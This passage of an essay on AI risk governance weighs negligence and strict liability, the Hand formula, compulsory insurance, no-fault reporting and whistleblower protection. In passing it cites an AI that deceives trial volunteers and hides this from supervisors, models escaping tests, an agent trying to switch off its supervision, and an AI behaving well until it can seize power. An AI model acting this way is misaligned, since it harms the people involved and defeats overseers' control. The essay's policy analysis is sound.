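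The figures for AI are especially uncertain. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, bgarfinkel notes that climate researchers can use tested models and historical data, while people studying misaligned AI rely on loose analogies and on current systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on how likely they thought a catastrophe was to begin with. The post also quotes an argument that when an analysis finds a very small risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If a company calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that its analysis is seriously flawed and the risk would be 10 percent in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 200.

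The examples also leave out the possibility that a careless developer will learn from an early failure, while its systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 80 percent of careless developers have an early failure and half of those then become careful. The chance that a developer is still careless when it builds a dangerous system falls from 20 to 12 percent, and the risk in the four-safeguard example falls from 2.6 to 1.6 percent. If all of those that had an early failure became careful, the risk would be 0.5 percent.

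The shuttle's history gives mixed support for this hope. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, although the O-rings were often damaged, and fell substantially only after the two disasters. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 percent, but a later change in how NASA applied foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80 percent. Visible damage did not prompt enough correction until people had died, and the improvement after *Challenger* did not last.

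Companies may also fix only the failures that people can see. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society. An extremely careless company might never reach this valley, because its products would fail too obviously to sell, but a company could reach it by fixing only the everyday faults, as Magma does in Cotra's scenario. Guest and colleagues also warn that partial progress on safety can give people a false sense of security, so they might stop looking for the remaining faults.

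## Whether the cause of failure changes the remedy

Critch and Russell write that a taxonomy of risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. By that standard, separating honest error, negligence, drift and indifference is worthwhile only if they need different remedies, and to a large extent they do. A company that took every reasonable precaution and still failed needs better methods, which a fine will not supply. A company whose leaders have accepted the harm may already know everything they could learn from a new study.

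This table gives rough judgments of how much each remedy would help against each cause.

| Remedy | Honest error | Negligence | Drift | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for negligence | Little | Much | Some | Some |
| Strict liability (payment without proof of fault) | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Compulsory insurance | Some | Much, if insurers can check precautions | Some | Some |
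| No-fault reporting | Much | Some | Much | Little |
| Independent safety staff, written answers to objections | Some | Much | Much | Little |
| Outside inspectors with legal power to stop a project | Some | Much | Much | Much |
| Whistleblower protection | Little | Some | Little | Much, if officials act |
| Better and cheaper safety methods | Much | Much | Some | Some |

Inspectors who can stop a project work best because their power does not depend on the company's motives. They can also compare current practice with the original standard, which people inside an organization stop doing as its standards slip. But inspectors need enough expertise to know when to stop a project, and the regulators of Boeing and Fukushima often lacked that expertise.

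Liability deters drift less than it deters plain negligence, because a threat works best on people who know they are taking a risk. NASA's booster engineers in 1985 mostly believed that the boosters were safe enough, so the prospect of a lawsuit would have given them little reason to reconsider. Liability could still help indirectly. Scholz found that inspections made managers notice dangers they had overlooked, and a large damages award against a competitor might do the same.

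### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a group of barges broke loose in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

The case came before Learned Hand, the judge who had ruled on the tugboats without radios. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

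B < P × L

Hand did not expect the formula to replace judgment. He noted that the danger varies with the weather and the crowding of the harbor, and that the burden includes more than money, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He decided only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Suppose an AI company could spend $50 million on a precaution that removes a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is twice its cost, so leaving it out is negligent.

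Now suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion. The precaution saves it only 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, so a company that cares only about its own money will leave the precaution out, even if it is certain to be caught and sued. It would need to have at least $50 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth buying.

Economists call a company "judgment proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant it should not have built at all.

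The formula also depends on an honest estimate of P. A company that put the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent would value the precaution at $10 million and think it wasteful. NASA's managers underestimated their risk by far more than that, so a court should use the estimate a reasonable company would have made.

For human extinction, the formula requires almost any precaution. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, removing even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is worth $80 million. The $50 million precaution would be required even if the risk were too small for anyone to estimate. The formula is more useful for ordinary shortcuts, such as skipping a two-week test, where the precaution costs so little that any plausible estimate of the danger would justify it.

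### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Under a negligence rule, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that American courts do not count not building the system as such a precaution. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the main mistake is to go ahead at all, courts would not find a developer negligent for that alone.

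Hawthorne says in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm other people, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. It is inadequate for the victim of an honest error, because a company that took reasonable care owes the victim nothing.

Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability for injuries. The rule covers uncommon activities that create a significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. After the Hugging Face breach, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued for applying the rule to advanced AI. A theft of passwords might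 not qualify, however, because it does no physical harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful.

Strict liability could prevent some honest errors as well as compensate victims. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a negligence rule only pushes companies to adopt well-established precautions, whereas a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new ones. This would matter a great deal if Amodei is right that training contains many traps nobody has found, since avoiding some honest errors takes more research than reasonable care requires.

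Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful work, since AI companies do not collect all the benefits of what they build. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on others as a hidden subsidy. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, would rather keep negligence as the main rule, but add a wider duty of care and a way to hold developers responsible for malfunctions.

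Courts could also make negligence easier to prove. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault without examining its software. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact way the harm came about was new or obscure. On that view, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that nobody had predicted hundreds of agents working together.

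A negligence rule has one advantage over strict liability when a company is judgment proof. Suppose the $50 million precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the company again has $20 billion to lose. Under strict liability, it pays for a disaster whether or not it took the precaution. The precaution therefore lowers its expected liability by only $20 million, from $60 million to $40 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution frees the company from liability. That saves it $60 million in expected liability, so it spends the $50 million.

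Shavell found that this holds more generally, but it depends on courts recognizing negligence. If victims could prove the omission only half the time, leaving out the precaution would cost the company an expected $30 million, so it would take the chance. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions require money rather than effort, as most AI precautions do. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect no single rule to suit every kind of AI harm, and these conflicting results give that view some support.

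### Catastrophes that no court can compensate

Nobody could sue after human extinction. After a smaller catastrophe, courts might still operate, but the company would go bankrupt well before it had paid everyone, and no payment could bring back the dead or return power that people had permanently lost. The threat of a lawsuit would also add little deterrence, because an executive who expects to die in the catastrophe already has a stronger reason to prevent it than any court could provide.

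Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

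Existing law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil wants to extend them to negligence and even to harm without fault. His example also awards 200 times the victims' actual losses, while the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the losses will rarely be constitutional. And no court has based punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes. In October 2026, he argued in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law was still inadequate.

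The punitive damages would depend on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An estimate of 0.02 percent would lead to damages of $200 million, and an estimate of 2 percent to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least gets to see how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

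The award in Weil's example covers the whole risk only if every company that takes the risk ends up in court. If only one in four does, a company can expect to pay $500 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that his plan would work badly if small failures rarely came before large ones. If an AI behaved well until it could seize power, as Bostrom fears, the courts would have no earlier failure to punish.

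A company might also prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely, as Cotra's Magma does. In a discussion of his proposal, Weil says that the damages should depend on how much the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That is the right principle, but the jury would have another very difficult number to estimate.

### Insurance before release

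Compulsory insurance can affect a company before anyone gets hurt. Weil would require more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities, and he still proposed this in a February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A company could not release a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. This would be useful against an overconfident company, because someone more cautious would also have to accept the risk.

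Shavell explains why the insurance would have to be compulsory. If someone with $30,000 buys full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Many companies in that position would rather not buy the insurance.

*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that whether insurance makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $100 billion loss in the first example. If it can check whether the company has taken the $50 million precaution, it can charge about $100 million less for a policy with the precaution in place, so the company will take it. If it can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and the company won't spend the $50 million. An insurer could easily confirm that a test machine has no internet connection, but would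 find it much harder to tell whether the staff on call would take an alarm seriously.

It is also unclear who would sell the insurance, given Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable harm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as already pulling back. A requirement to insure against the worst outcomes might therefore amount to a ban. A lower requirement would be easier to meet but would leave companies with little reason to worry about losses above it.

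In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act limited what American nuclear power operators would owe after an accident and required them to insure up to that limit. Weil thinks the same arrangement would be a mistake for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI system of unlimited ability, so developers should bear the whole risk.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) suggests that AI companies jointly own an insurer. Trout and his coauthors complain that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The insurer would set standards, have companies review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Each company would have money at risk if another was careless, and would know enough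 to recognize carelessness. But rivals can also miss the same problem, as the four companies whose models escaped from tests did.

Some opponents of regulation now present liability as a substitute. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says this is no argument against regulating them. He seems clearly right about irreversible harm, since any remedy has to work before the harm occurs. Weil calls liability the centerpiece of AI policy but also wants other measures to fill the gaps.

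### Punishment and learning

Punishment can make the next accident more likely. People who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake have a reason to hide it, and then nobody else can learn from it. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection when they reported their own mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase presumably came from mistakes that controllers would previously have kept to themselves.

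American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version that would be anonymous, assign no blame and look for faults in the system.

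No-fault reporting suits honest error and drift. When an organization drifts, each person may see only one small departure from the rules, but someone who reads hundreds of reports can notice the pattern. No-fault reporting might also have helped OpenAI combine what different staff knew before the Hugging Face breach.

The main objection to no-fault systems is that they protect indifferent people. If reporting brought immunity, a company could switch off a safeguard, report the result and do the same thing the next month. Aviation deals with this by refusing protection for deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Safety specialists call the general principle "just culture", meaning that an organization should punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. To judge which occurred, managers often ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing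 in the same situation.

Asking whether an employee's colleagues would have done the same thing is fair to a junior employee, but it works badly when the whole organization has drifted into unsafe practices, because everyone's colleagues would have. Most of NASA's booster engineers would have passed this test. Dekker, who has written a book on just culture, argues that who draws the line between honest mistakes and recklessness matters more than where they draw it. Managers who draw it themselves may decide that an employee was reckless and that their own decision to cut the safety budget was an honest mistake.

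A better approach may be to protect the people who report but not the company. An engineer who admitted to leaving a test machine online would keep their job, and the company would still owe money to anyone its model had attacked. But the company might then discourage reports, because plaintiffs could use them as evidence, as California has done with OpenAI's disclosures.

Aviation offers a partial solution to this too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but nobody can use its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still prove the same facts in other ways. Barkett and colleagues also recommend the NTSB as a model because it is independent of both the airlines and their regulator.

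Weil's punitive damages conflict with reporting more directly, because companies would owe the most for the near misses that others most need to hear about. Suppose a company would owe $2 billion if it disclosed a near miss, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone will discover it anyway. Hiding it would cost an expected $400 million, so the company stays silent. To make disclosure cheaper, courts would have to charge less than $400 million for a near miss the company reports, or more than $10 billion for one it hides. The chance of discovery could easily be lower than 20 percent, since two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

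### What survives an indifferent leadership

Barkett and colleagues designed their proposals to address drift. They argue that drift happens while people follow the rules, so adding more rules will not be enough. They propose that safety staff report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for releasing products, and that safety staff be able to delay a release without those managers overruling them. They also propose that when an employee objects on safety grounds, the company record the objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone who is not under pressure to release the product.

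Before each release, they would also have staff imagine that it had ended in disaster and work out which decisions had led to that outcome. A model would move from one stage of release to the next only when there was positive evidence that it was safe, and good results with earlier models would not count as proof.

These proposals fit the *Challenger* case well. NASA would have had to explain to Thiokol's engineers in writing why it was safe to launch in such cold, and someone outside the launch program would have read the answer. NASA had no good explanation, and having to write one might have made that obvious. The same measures would help a company that is merely rushed, because they make it harder to drop a test unnoticed. They would have done less for OpenAI in June 2026, because the staff on call saw no need to stop the test and so raised no objection that required an answer.

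An indifferent leadership could defeat most of these remedies without breaking a rule. It could choose a compliant head of safety, cut the safety team's budget, or close the team down. It could answer every objection with a sentence saying that the company had considered the risk and accepted it. The exercise of imagining a disaster would produce a document that nobody used.

Leaders who fear a written record can also prevent one from being made. Valukas found that some GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Written answers are still worth requiring because they would later help an investigator distinguish recklessness from negligence, though a reckless company would avoid giving honest ones for the same reason.

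Barkett and colleagues' proposals for outsiders are more robust. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can examine a model without the developer's permission, take no money from the developer, and can publish what they find. An indifferent company could not dismiss these evaluators, though it could hide things from them. Today's evaluators depend on agreements that the companies can end, so the proposals would require a law. The evaluators would also need a regulator with the power to act on their findings, because a good description of the harm will not by itself stop leaders who have already accepted it.

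### Warnings from inside

Outsiders often learn about a company's indifference from an employee. When leaders know about a danger and carry on, the evidence is already inside the company, so protecting the people who reveal it can be more useful than another test. Whistleblower protection does little against honest error or drift, because few people then think there is anything to reveal.

Retaliation can silence people who were never its target. Nobody had directly threatened one GM employee, but Valukas reported that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed the company had forced his predecessor out for doing so.

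Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what could make AI dangerous is legal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. California law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but workers elsewhere may have to rely on their company's promise not to retaliate.

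Protecting whistleblowers also does little if nobody acts on their warnings. After OceanGate fired David Lochridge, he complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, the agency moved slowly, and he eventually dropped the complaint. *Titan* imploded five years after he complained, and the US Coast Guard later called the agency's slow response a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

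### Precautions that unwilling developers might take

Another approach is to make precautions cheaper for developers who will never want to be careful. In the earlier example, the company with $20 billion to lose refused to spend $50 million on a precaution that was worth only $20 million to it. If researchers could cut the cost to $15 million, the company would take the precaution for its own benefit. Skipping it would also be more obviously negligent at the lower cost, which would help victims in court.

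Shlegeris wants this kind of work for less responsible developers. Even a free precaution may fail if it annoys a busy team, so the best precautions would be finished software that needs little attention and solves a problem the company already has. For example, a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files might also catch an agent trying to switch off its own supervision. Researchers could publish such tools openly so that a company with no safety team could use them.

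Some of the most important precautions will always be expensive because they are meant to delay or prevent a release. No software can make it cheap to hold back a valuable model for six months. A developer with a comfortable lead might wait voluntarily, but an indifferent one would probably need an enforceable order.
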